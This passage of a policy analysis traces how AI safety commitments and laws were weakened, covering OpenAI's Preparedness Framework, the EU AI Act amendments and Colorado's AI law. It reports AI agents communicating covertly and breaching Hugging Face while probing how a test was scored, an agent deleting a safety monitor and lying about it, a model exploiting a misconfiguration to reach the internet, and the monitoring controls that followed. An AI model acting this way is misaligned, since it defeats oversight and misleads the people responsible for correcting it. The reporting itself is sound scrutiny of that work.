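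Officials were more accommodating when Anthropic had something its competitors lacked. After the company announced Mythos in April, White House officials discussed working with it on the model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Michael himself called the model "a separate national security moment". The Pentagon would have found the limits much harder to avoid if every leading developer had insisted on them. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but they spoke for themselves, and their employers kept their Pentagon agreements.

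## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its clause on competitors

Anthropic's limits on military use lost much of their effect because other companies would supply the Pentagon without such limits. OpenAI planned for careless competitors in its Preparedness Framework, which since April 2025 has let it lower its safety requirements if another developer has a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have used this clause, even in 2026, when its agents broke into another company's systems and one of its models reached the framework's highest danger level for the first time.

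### From four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, graded each model's dangers as low, medium, high or critical, first without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its grades with safeguards were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were high or lower.

That version was in force for 484 days, until OpenAI replaced it on 15 April 2025. The Decoder noted that the change came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. A Critical model introduces an unprecedented danger, for example by helping an expert design a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

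| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Release | Only if the danger with safeguards is medium or lower | Only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Only if the danger with safeguards is high or lower | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
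| Critical cyber ability (first of two tests) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Doing so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Some of the changes made the framework stricter. Perhaps no model will ever be able to attack all software, but less than 17 months after changing the wording, OpenAI judged that one could attack many hardened systems. The company also stopped judging safeguards by repeating the danger tests on the protected model, a method it called "flawed". A model trained to refuse dangerous questions can do badly on those tests even if a determined user could get past the refusals. Reviewing each safeguard separately makes more sense, but it relies on judgement instead of a test score.

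Other changes were partial repeals. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Fortune (2025) reported complaints that this made testing for disinformation voluntary. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, points out that a model rated "critical" for persuasion under the 2023 version could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, which society could hardly cope with by itself. OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons and self-copying models to a list of subjects for further research.

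The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decisions under the framework, including decisions to change its text. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by OpenAI's leaders makes recommendations but cannot block a decision. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

### Could anyone check the conditions?

OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor "releases a high-risk system" without comparable safeguards. The framework's clause also covers a system that the competitor has developed but not released, and it sets four conditions.

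| Condition | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. | Only partly. Researchers can try to jailbreak a public model but cannot examine one that a competitor uses internally. |
| Lowering its requirements would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. | No. The clause contains no figure, and OpenAI need not publish its analysis. |
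| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment. | Yes, once it has done so, but there is no deadline. |
| OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to prove this. | Only as far as the shared information allows. |

An outsider could therefore confirm that OpenAI had announced an adjustment, but would mostly have to trust the company's stated reasons. The clause also has no time limit, so OpenAI would not have to restore its old requirements if the competitor improved its safeguards.

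The fourth condition alone would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a great deal. Suppose they stop 99% of attempts at misuse and a competitor's stop 60%. OpenAI could let its own fall to 61% and still be more careful than the competitor. The second condition is meant to prevent this, but whether it does depends on the kind of danger, as does the effect of a pause by Anthropic alone. OpenAI could argue that weaker filters against misuse would add little risk, but it could not reasonably say the same about weaker controls on its own agents.

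Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause that drew criticism, and this route deserves at least as much scrutiny. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. If a competitor was careless, the group could therefore find OpenAI's existing safeguards sufficient, and the company would not have to announce an adjustment because it had not formally made one.

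OpenAI did not cite the clause in its main posts on the GPT-6 Astra model in August and September 2026. It defended the model's release by describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge any use of the clause, so the omission is fairly good evidence that the company had not formally used it.

### The promise of computing power

A company can also fail to keep a promise that has no exit clause. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years.

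Under the pledge's wording, OpenAI could have meant a fifth of that capacity every year, or one year's fifth spread over four years, which would be only 5% a year. The pledge covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's total would shrink as capacity grew. If capacity grew tenfold, even the more generous reading would amount to 2% of the new total.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year period. The 2023 framework had named Superalignment among the teams that would help recommend safeguards.

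Without published figures, outsiders had to rely on people who had worked there or knew the team. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by stating an amount for each year and reporting what the team used.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. Agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

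In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the company had suitable protection but did not apply it to its own experiment. It had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every test in which models used tools.

The framework was poorly suited to this kind of accident. It mostly governs the release of models and their large-scale internal use, and it is unclear whether a test with 1,200 agents counts as either. The damage was also far below the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI therefore had to decide for itself how to respond.

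It first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored access one project at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what changed in the meantime:

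- Detectors now examine a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
- If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work.
- The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

This 20% may be easier to protect than the Superalignment team's share. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools, so a research team cannot save the computing power by turning down another team's request.

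### Astra becomes the first Critical model

While OpenAI was dealing with the breach, its staff found that an unreleased model, Astra, was unusually good at cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls and continued with the rest.

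OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known flaws, but its training data might have included some of the answers. The company therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found two other, unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

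The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company probably complied with that wording, because it considered its new controls sufficient by the time it confirmed the rating. But in 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it apparently did not make that update. OpenAI described Astra's safeguards in a blog post but did not publish a general standard for Critical models. Its managers were therefore deciding what would satisfy the rule while a major product depended on their decision.

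AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Only a small group of testers could initially use its most advanced cyber abilities, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

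OpenAI's evidence that Astra was safer than earlier models came mostly from its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised, forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very difficult or impossible tasks and left nearby security systems as bait. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The difference is impressive, but the tests covered a situation OpenAI already knew about. In October the company disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

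### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training used a mistake in the network's settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company now has a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

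Eight days after the incident, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding the model back, and cited the delay as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards.

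The table separates the framework's requirements from the decisions that OpenAI's managers made themselves.

| Step in 2026 | What the framework required | What managers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses after the July breach | No specific response | The pauses and their length |
| Stricter controls on Astra from 7 August | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical | Which controls to use and which work could continue |
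| Largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August | Extra safeguards, because the run was for future versions of Astra | How much evidence of good behaviour to wait for |
| Critical rating and limited release in September | Sufficient safeguards during development and before release | Who would get the advanced cyber abilities first |
| 11-day pause after 20 September | A review of whether the safeguards were sufficient | Stopping training and testing while the company dealt with the problem |
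| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | No release without sufficient safeguards | Unclear, because OpenAI did not name the rule it applied |

The framework affected how OpenAI handled Astra. Staff had written its definition of Critical before they knew which model would meet it, and managers would have found the definition awkward to ignore. But the longest and broadest pauses were largely voluntary. They depended on managers who were worried by two recent incidents, and the framework would not require their successors to make similar pauses.

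A Critical rating also does not stop OpenAI from releasing a model. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI planned to offer it within weeks to all approved customers of its programme for authorised security work. Defenders who find flaws first have a chance to fix them, but the arrangement relies on OpenAI's vetting, which the framework does not require an outsider to check.

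### The rewrite that had not appeared

In its post of 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had apparently not published a new version by early December, so the April 2025 text still applied, including the clause on competitors.

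The company's practice had moved well beyond that text. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to set out these practices. By November it required one safety review before employees could use a research model and another before public release. It also trained its frontier models without live internet access.

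Google's practice had loosened years before the company deleted its promise, whereas OpenAI made its practice stricter without updating its framework to match. OpenAI's change is clearly better for safety, but until the company writes the new measures into the framework, it can drop them as easily as Google can drop its ethics reviews.

### A common limit for every developer

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Frontier developers would agree on these limits and raise them as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before it passed each threshold. This would require a careless competitor to strengthen its safeguards, whereas the 2025 clause gives OpenAI a reason to reduce its own.

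Altman and Brockman argued that even an AI that shared human values could leave people without control if it became too intelligent for them to understand. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control. They also mentioned the competitive disadvantage of the September pause. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* summarizes their argument that a company that slows down alone cannot tell whether the others are doing the same.

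To measure progress towards the limits, they favoured perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed on 22 November. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. Over N pieces, the log-perplexity is:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

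A lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI measured about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A newer model began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to an average probability (a geometric mean) of 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, 47% for the newer model and about 50% for the next step. The gaps are small, so developers would need to measure them precisely and in the same way.

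That would be difficult because OpenAI calculated its figures on private code that outsiders cannot see, and other developers use different texts. Pachocki acknowledged that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within a limit while making its model considerably more dangerous, unless the limit also depended on other tests, as OpenAI suggests.

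Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They suggested only that the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Amodei's proposal of the same day goes further because it would give regulators legal power to block a model. OpenAI's proposal would rest on an agreement among companies, and each company would need some way to check what the others were doing before it could safely rely on their promises.

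## AI laws changed before they applied: the European Union and Colorado

The European Union and Colorado both passed broad AI laws in 2024, and legislators changed both in 2026, before the laws' central duties had applied to anyone. The laws had looked much harder to undo than a company's framework or a President's order, because a statute stays in place until a legislature changes it, while OpenAI can drop a voluntary safety measure in an afternoon. The parts of the European law that already applied were changed much less.

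### The staged start of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were due to begin in stages over the next three years. This gave companies time to adapt their products and governments time to appoint regulators and publish guidance. The table compares the original dates with those in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act.

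| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses, and a duty to train staff in AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but the training duty is weaker |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
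| Transparency duties, including machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that systems already on sale have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI-generated sexual images of real people without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

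A stand-alone system is high-risk if it does one of the jobs listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or identifying people from their faces. A system built into a product, such as a medical device or a lift, is high-risk if people's safety depends on it and other EU law requires an outside check of the product.

Developers of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, document how the system works and make sure people can oversee it. They must also make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Some organisations that use such systems, mainly public bodies, must first assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. These duties matter most to people who never chose to use AI, such as a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects.

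### How "no pause" became a postponement

The campaign for delay started more than a year before the high-risk duties were due. In February 2025 the US Vice President, JD Vance, attacked the EU's rules as "excessive", according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). The Polish government drafted proposals to "stop the clock" on parts of the AI Act. Pinsent Masons (2025), a law firm, notes that the EU had recently used this method to postpone its rules on companies' sustainability reports.

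On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies published a letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Euronews' *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025) reports that they wanted the pause to cover the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The signatories included the French AI developer Mistral, as well as Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, which mostly use AI that others build. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* reports that American companies, including Alphabet and Meta, were also asking for a delay.

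The Commission, which proposes EU laws, refused the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said there would be "no grace period" and "no pause", because the Act set legal deadlines (Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025)). On 22 September another official, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not being considered (Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025)).

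Fifty-eight days later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Volman's statement remained true because most of the Act would still go ahead, but Regnier's did not. A company that had believed Regnier might have spent a lot of money to meet a deadline that then moved.

The proposal was part of a much wider effort to cut regulation. EU leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, and the Commission had proposed ten packages of changes since February 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The law firm Morgan Lewis attributes the AI amendments to industry pressure and to worries that official guidance would be late (*EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations*, 2026). Both are probably right, and they are connected, because late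 guidance gave companies their best argument.

The Commission first proposed a flexible start. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other guidance were ready, or 12 months after for AI built into products. Even without that confirmation, they would have begun by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, dropped the flexible part and made those two dates the fixed start dates.

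The EU had to finish amending the AI Act before 2 August 2026, or the old duties would have begun. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, and negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* records the final vote, on 16 June, as 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was 250 days after the proposal and six days before the deadline.

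Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, and the delay was not the only reason. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the Patriots for Europe, a right-wing group, refused to back the compromise and that many French liberals and Socialists abstained. The two members who led the work in Parliament also described the result differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing the pause button", while Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, stressed that it had preserved the Act's structure.

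### Lasting effects of the postponement

The delay can keep some systems exempt long after the new dates. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The amendments make clear that a company that has sold just one unit by then can go on selling identical copies without meeting the high-risk requirements. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 will therefore be exempt, though it would not have been under the old timetable.

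Many AI products change so often that they may soon lose this exemption, although companies will have a reason to argue that each change is minor. The exemption also encourages developers to keep an old design when a newer one might be safer. Developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private employer's system has no such deadline.

Parliament and the Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as high-risk unless a failure would endanger people. They exempted machinery from most of the Act and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028. If the Commission does this properly, the change removes duplication with little loss of protection for the public.

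The training duty is the clearest example of a weakened rule. From February 2025, companies that supply or use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they need only "take measures to support" that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The stronger version was in force for 540 days. It was hard to enforce because nobody had defined how much a hospital clerk, for example, needed to know.

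### New bans and duties that went ahead

The amendments made the Act stricter in one important respect by banning "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. A developer breaks the ban by selling a system meant for this purpose, or a general system that lets users easily and repeatedly get such images and lacks adequate safeguards against it. The same test applies to child abuse material.

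The Commission's AI Office also gained more power. It now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can inspect and fine the company. If the company ignores an order, the office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

The executives failed to stop the duties on general-purpose models, which took effect 30 days after their letter. The Commission could hardly have changed the law in that time, even if it had wanted to. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Companies that sell recruitment software got another 16 months to comply with their rules, but frontier developers got no relief from the rules aimed most directly at them.

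### Were the missing standards a good reason?

The best defence of the delay is that companies didn't yet know how to comply. The Act requires, for example, that a system be sufficiently accurate, and a technical standard turns that requirement into tests an engineer can run. A company that follows an official standard can presume it has met the legal requirement. But according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the committee responsible for the standards had indicated that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after the duties were due to start.

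Without the standards, a careful company would have had to design its own tests and perhaps redo them later. Large companies could have afforded this more easily than small ones. Several countries had also been slow to set up the authorities to supervise the rules, so companies in different countries might have faced different interpretations or no supervision. Parliament and the Council concluded that keeping the original date did not justify the extra cost.

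These are good reasons for some delay, but they do not justify all of it. If the standards had arrived in December 2026 and the Commission had confirmed them at once, the duties on stand-alone systems would have started in June 2027 under the Commission's proposal. The fixed date gave companies certainty, but it is about six months later, and people affected by these systems go without the protection during that time.

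The postponement could also have been narrower. A company does not need a technical standard to keep a record of what its system does or to name an employee who can overrule it. Parliament and the Council could have started such duties on time and postponed only those that depended on standards, or started all the duties on time and suspended fines for a year. Companies would still have complained about doing the work in stages, but regulators would have begun to learn how the systems were used.

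The new dates may move again. In the introduction to the amendments, Parliament and the Council wrote that the Commission "should" make sure supporting material is ready in time, but set no penalty if it isn't. Governments and standards bodies caused much of the original delay, and as long as the duties depend on their work, they can cause another postponement by being late.

### Colorado's 2024 Act

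Colorado's law was narrower than Europe's but also aimed at "high-risk" AI. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or medical care. The law would have required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats groups such as women or older workers.

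The main practical requirement was to look for the problem in advance. An employer using AI to sort job applications would have had to set up a programme to manage the system's risks, regularly assess its impact, and tell applicants that AI was involved.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 despite reservations and called for revisions before it took effect, according to National Law Review (2026). It was due to take effect in February 2026, which left about 20 months to revise it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that attempts to amend the Act failed in the 2025 legislative session. Legislators then moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

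By the following spring, Colorado was also defending the Act in federal court against lawsuits by xAI and the US Justice Department, which both sought to stop it. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case continues and does not decide whether the law is valid.

Four days later, senators introduced a bill to replace the Act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the Senate approved the bill by 34 votes to 1 on 7 May and the House by 57 to 6 on 9 May. Polis signed it on 14 May, 13 days after it was introduced and 47 days before the old Act would have taken effect.

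The bill's quick passage suggests that the lawsuits mattered, although they were probably not the only cause. Businesses had criticised the risk and impact assessments for two years, and the governor had wanted changes from the beginning. A bill that passes almost unanimously within two weeks has usually been under negotiation for longer, so the court order may have affected the timing of this one more than its content.

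### What the replacement leaves out

The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that legislators removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

| Subject | 2024 Act, which never took effect | Replacement, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI systems | Systems that use personal data and materially influence an important decision about someone |
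| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty, although existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Removed |
| Impact assessments | Required | Removed |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required |
| After an unfavourable decision | An explanation and a chance to appeal | An explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data and reconsideration by a person |

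Some of the remaining rules are valuable. A tenant rejected because a database confused two people with the same name can find out and have the mistake corrected. Developers must give their customers technical documentation that includes the system's known limitations, and both developers and customers must keep records for three years. Holland & Knight (2026) highlights another strict provision, which cancels contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of such a system.

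But these rights depend on people complaining about their own cases, and discrimination is often visible only across many cases. Suppose a recruitment system rejects 600 of 1,000 men and 700 of 1,000 equally qualified women. Each of the 700 women may receive an accurate explanation that mentions her experience or her test score. None of them can tell that 100 would have been accepted if the system had treated both groups alike. An impact assessment could have revealed the gap before the employer used the system.

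The state's attorney general could still discover the pattern from company records, but until 2030 must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Individuals gain no new right to sue. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC complained that legislators had removed "many important safety and testing requirements". That description is fair, though the requirements had not yet taken effect.

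Supporters of the replacement could answer that a modest law in effect is better than an ambitious one held up in court. A duty to notify people is also cheaper to meet and harder to challenge as interference with what an AI system produces. But xAI's case was still pending when Polis signed the replacement and might delay the new start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

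### Federal attempts to override state laws

Colorado changed its own law, but federal politicians had been trying to override state AI laws for about a year. In one early attempt to do so by statute, supporters put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to part of BEAD, a federal broadband grant programme.

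The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make companies alter "truthful" AI outputs. It singled out Colorado's Act as an example, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC missed the deadline by 112 days and published only a proposal, on 1 July 2026.

| Attempt | Legal form | What it achieved in law by late November 2026 |
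|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Part of a federal bill | Nothing, because the Senate removed it |
| Executive Order 14365 | Presidential order to federal officials | It led to federal action against state laws and put some grants at risk, but cancelled no state law |
| FTC statement | Proposed agency policy | Nothing, because it was still a proposal |

Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC argues that people expect an AI system to be accurate unless they learn otherwise. A company that secretly distorts the system's answers to serve an ideological aim may therefore be deceiving them. Under this theory, a state law that requires the distortion conflicts with federal law and is "impliedly preempted" (FTC, 2026).

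The claim that the two laws conflict is the weakest step in the argument. The law firm Steptoe points out in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* that the proposal itself would let a company obey both by prominently telling users that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy they might expect. If a notice solves the problem, it is hard to see why federal law has to override the state law.

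EPIC (2026) argues that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the FTC has no power to override state law in this way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the proposed statement would violate the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough (EFF, 2026). Both groups asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. Even if the FTC adopted it, a court would have to decide whether its theory was correct.

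The FTC's proposal was also out of date when it appeared, because it used Colorado's 2024 Act as its example 48 days after Polis had signed the replacement. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told News From The States that the proposal's real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption".

This kind of pressure can work without a legal victory, because a state that expects years of litigation and the loss of grants may prefer to compromise. But it does not always work. Also in May 2026, an industry group asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reports. The group counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, may determine which of those laws remain in force.

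### Why a long lead time cuts both ways

Both legislatures sensibly delayed the duties in their laws, because companies need time to redesign their systems, such as those used for recruitment. If the rules applied at once, many companies would break them and others would withdraw useful products. Regulators also need time to hire staff and explain what they expect.

The period before a law applies also gives opponents a chance to reopen it while it has few defenders. Companies can already estimate what compliance will cost, and their executives can sign a letter about it, but most of the people who would benefit don't know that they would. In Colorado, no applicant had yet got a job because an impact assessment exposed a biased system, so nobody could tell legislators what repeal would take away. Once a law applies, companies that have paid to comply have less reason to want it repealed,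 because repeal would help competitors that put off the expense.

Uncertainty about the start date can make the problem worse. Suppose early preparation costs a company $1 million, while rushing at the end costs $1.3 million. If q is the chance that legislators scrap the duty at the last moment, waiting costs an average of (1 − q) × $1.3 million, which is cheaper than preparing early if q exceeds about 23%. A postponement saves less than a repeal because the company must still pay eventually, but it removes the need to rush. If enough companies wait, they can truthfully tell legislators that the industry is not ready.

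After 2026, companies have good reason to expect AI laws to change before they apply. The European Commission ruled out a pause and then proposed one, while Colorado moved its Act's start date once and then replaced the Act. Companies that prepared early for the European deadline spent money sooner than they had to, and some of the work done for Colorado's Act became unnecessary. This may make them slower to prepare for future AI laws.

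Legislators can make rules apply sooner when they want to. The EU's ban on nudification applies 128 days after the amendments entered into force, and California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it. Opponents of those rules had little time to undo them. The comparison is imperfect because publishing a safety framework or blocking one kind of image is easier than checking a recruitment system for bias. But the AI Act's high-risk duties will have a lead time of 40 months for stand-alone systems and 48 months for those built into products, if the dates do not move again.

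## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The safeguards with the strongest legal form spent the least time in force. Only a legislature could change the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's 2024 Act, but they never applied to anyone. Google's ban on AI weapons lasted longest, at 2,434 days, even though it had the weakest legal form and Google could delete it at any time.

In the table below, the time from proposal to reversal runs from the first public call for the change.

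| Guardrail | Legal form | Who could change it | Time in force | From proposal to reversal | Main reason given | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ban on AI for weapons and abusive surveillance | Principle on a web page | Google | 2,434 days | No public proposal | Democracies should lead in AI | The cost-benefit test |
| Biden's AI safety order | Executive order | Any President | 448 days | About six months, from the Republican platform | Obstacles to American "AI dominance" | Rules for agencies, finished guidance and a renamed testing institute |
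| Anthropic's promise to pause | Safety framework | Anthropic | 889 days | No public proposal | Careless rivals would carry on | Existing safeguards, and a delay in two situations |
| OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | Safety framework | OpenAI | 484 days | No public proposal | Some dangers and tests did not fit | Two danger levels for three kinds of danger |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Contract | Both parties together | Since 2024; Anthropic has kept them | Several months of talks, then a three-day ultimatum | The law should set the limits, not a supplier | The text, without the Pentagon's war-related work |
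| Ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export order | Commerce Department | 18 days | Up to 18 days, from Anthropic's objection | Officials published no standard for lifting it | Anthropic's offer of government testing |
| EU duties on high-risk AI | Statute | Parliament and Council | **Never applied** | 389 days from the executives' letter, 250 from the formal proposal | Technical standards were late | Most duties, with later dates |
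| Colorado's 2024 Act | Statute | Legislature and governor | **Never applied** | About two years from the governor's first call, 13 days from the final bill | Burden of the assessments | Notice, explanation and appeal |

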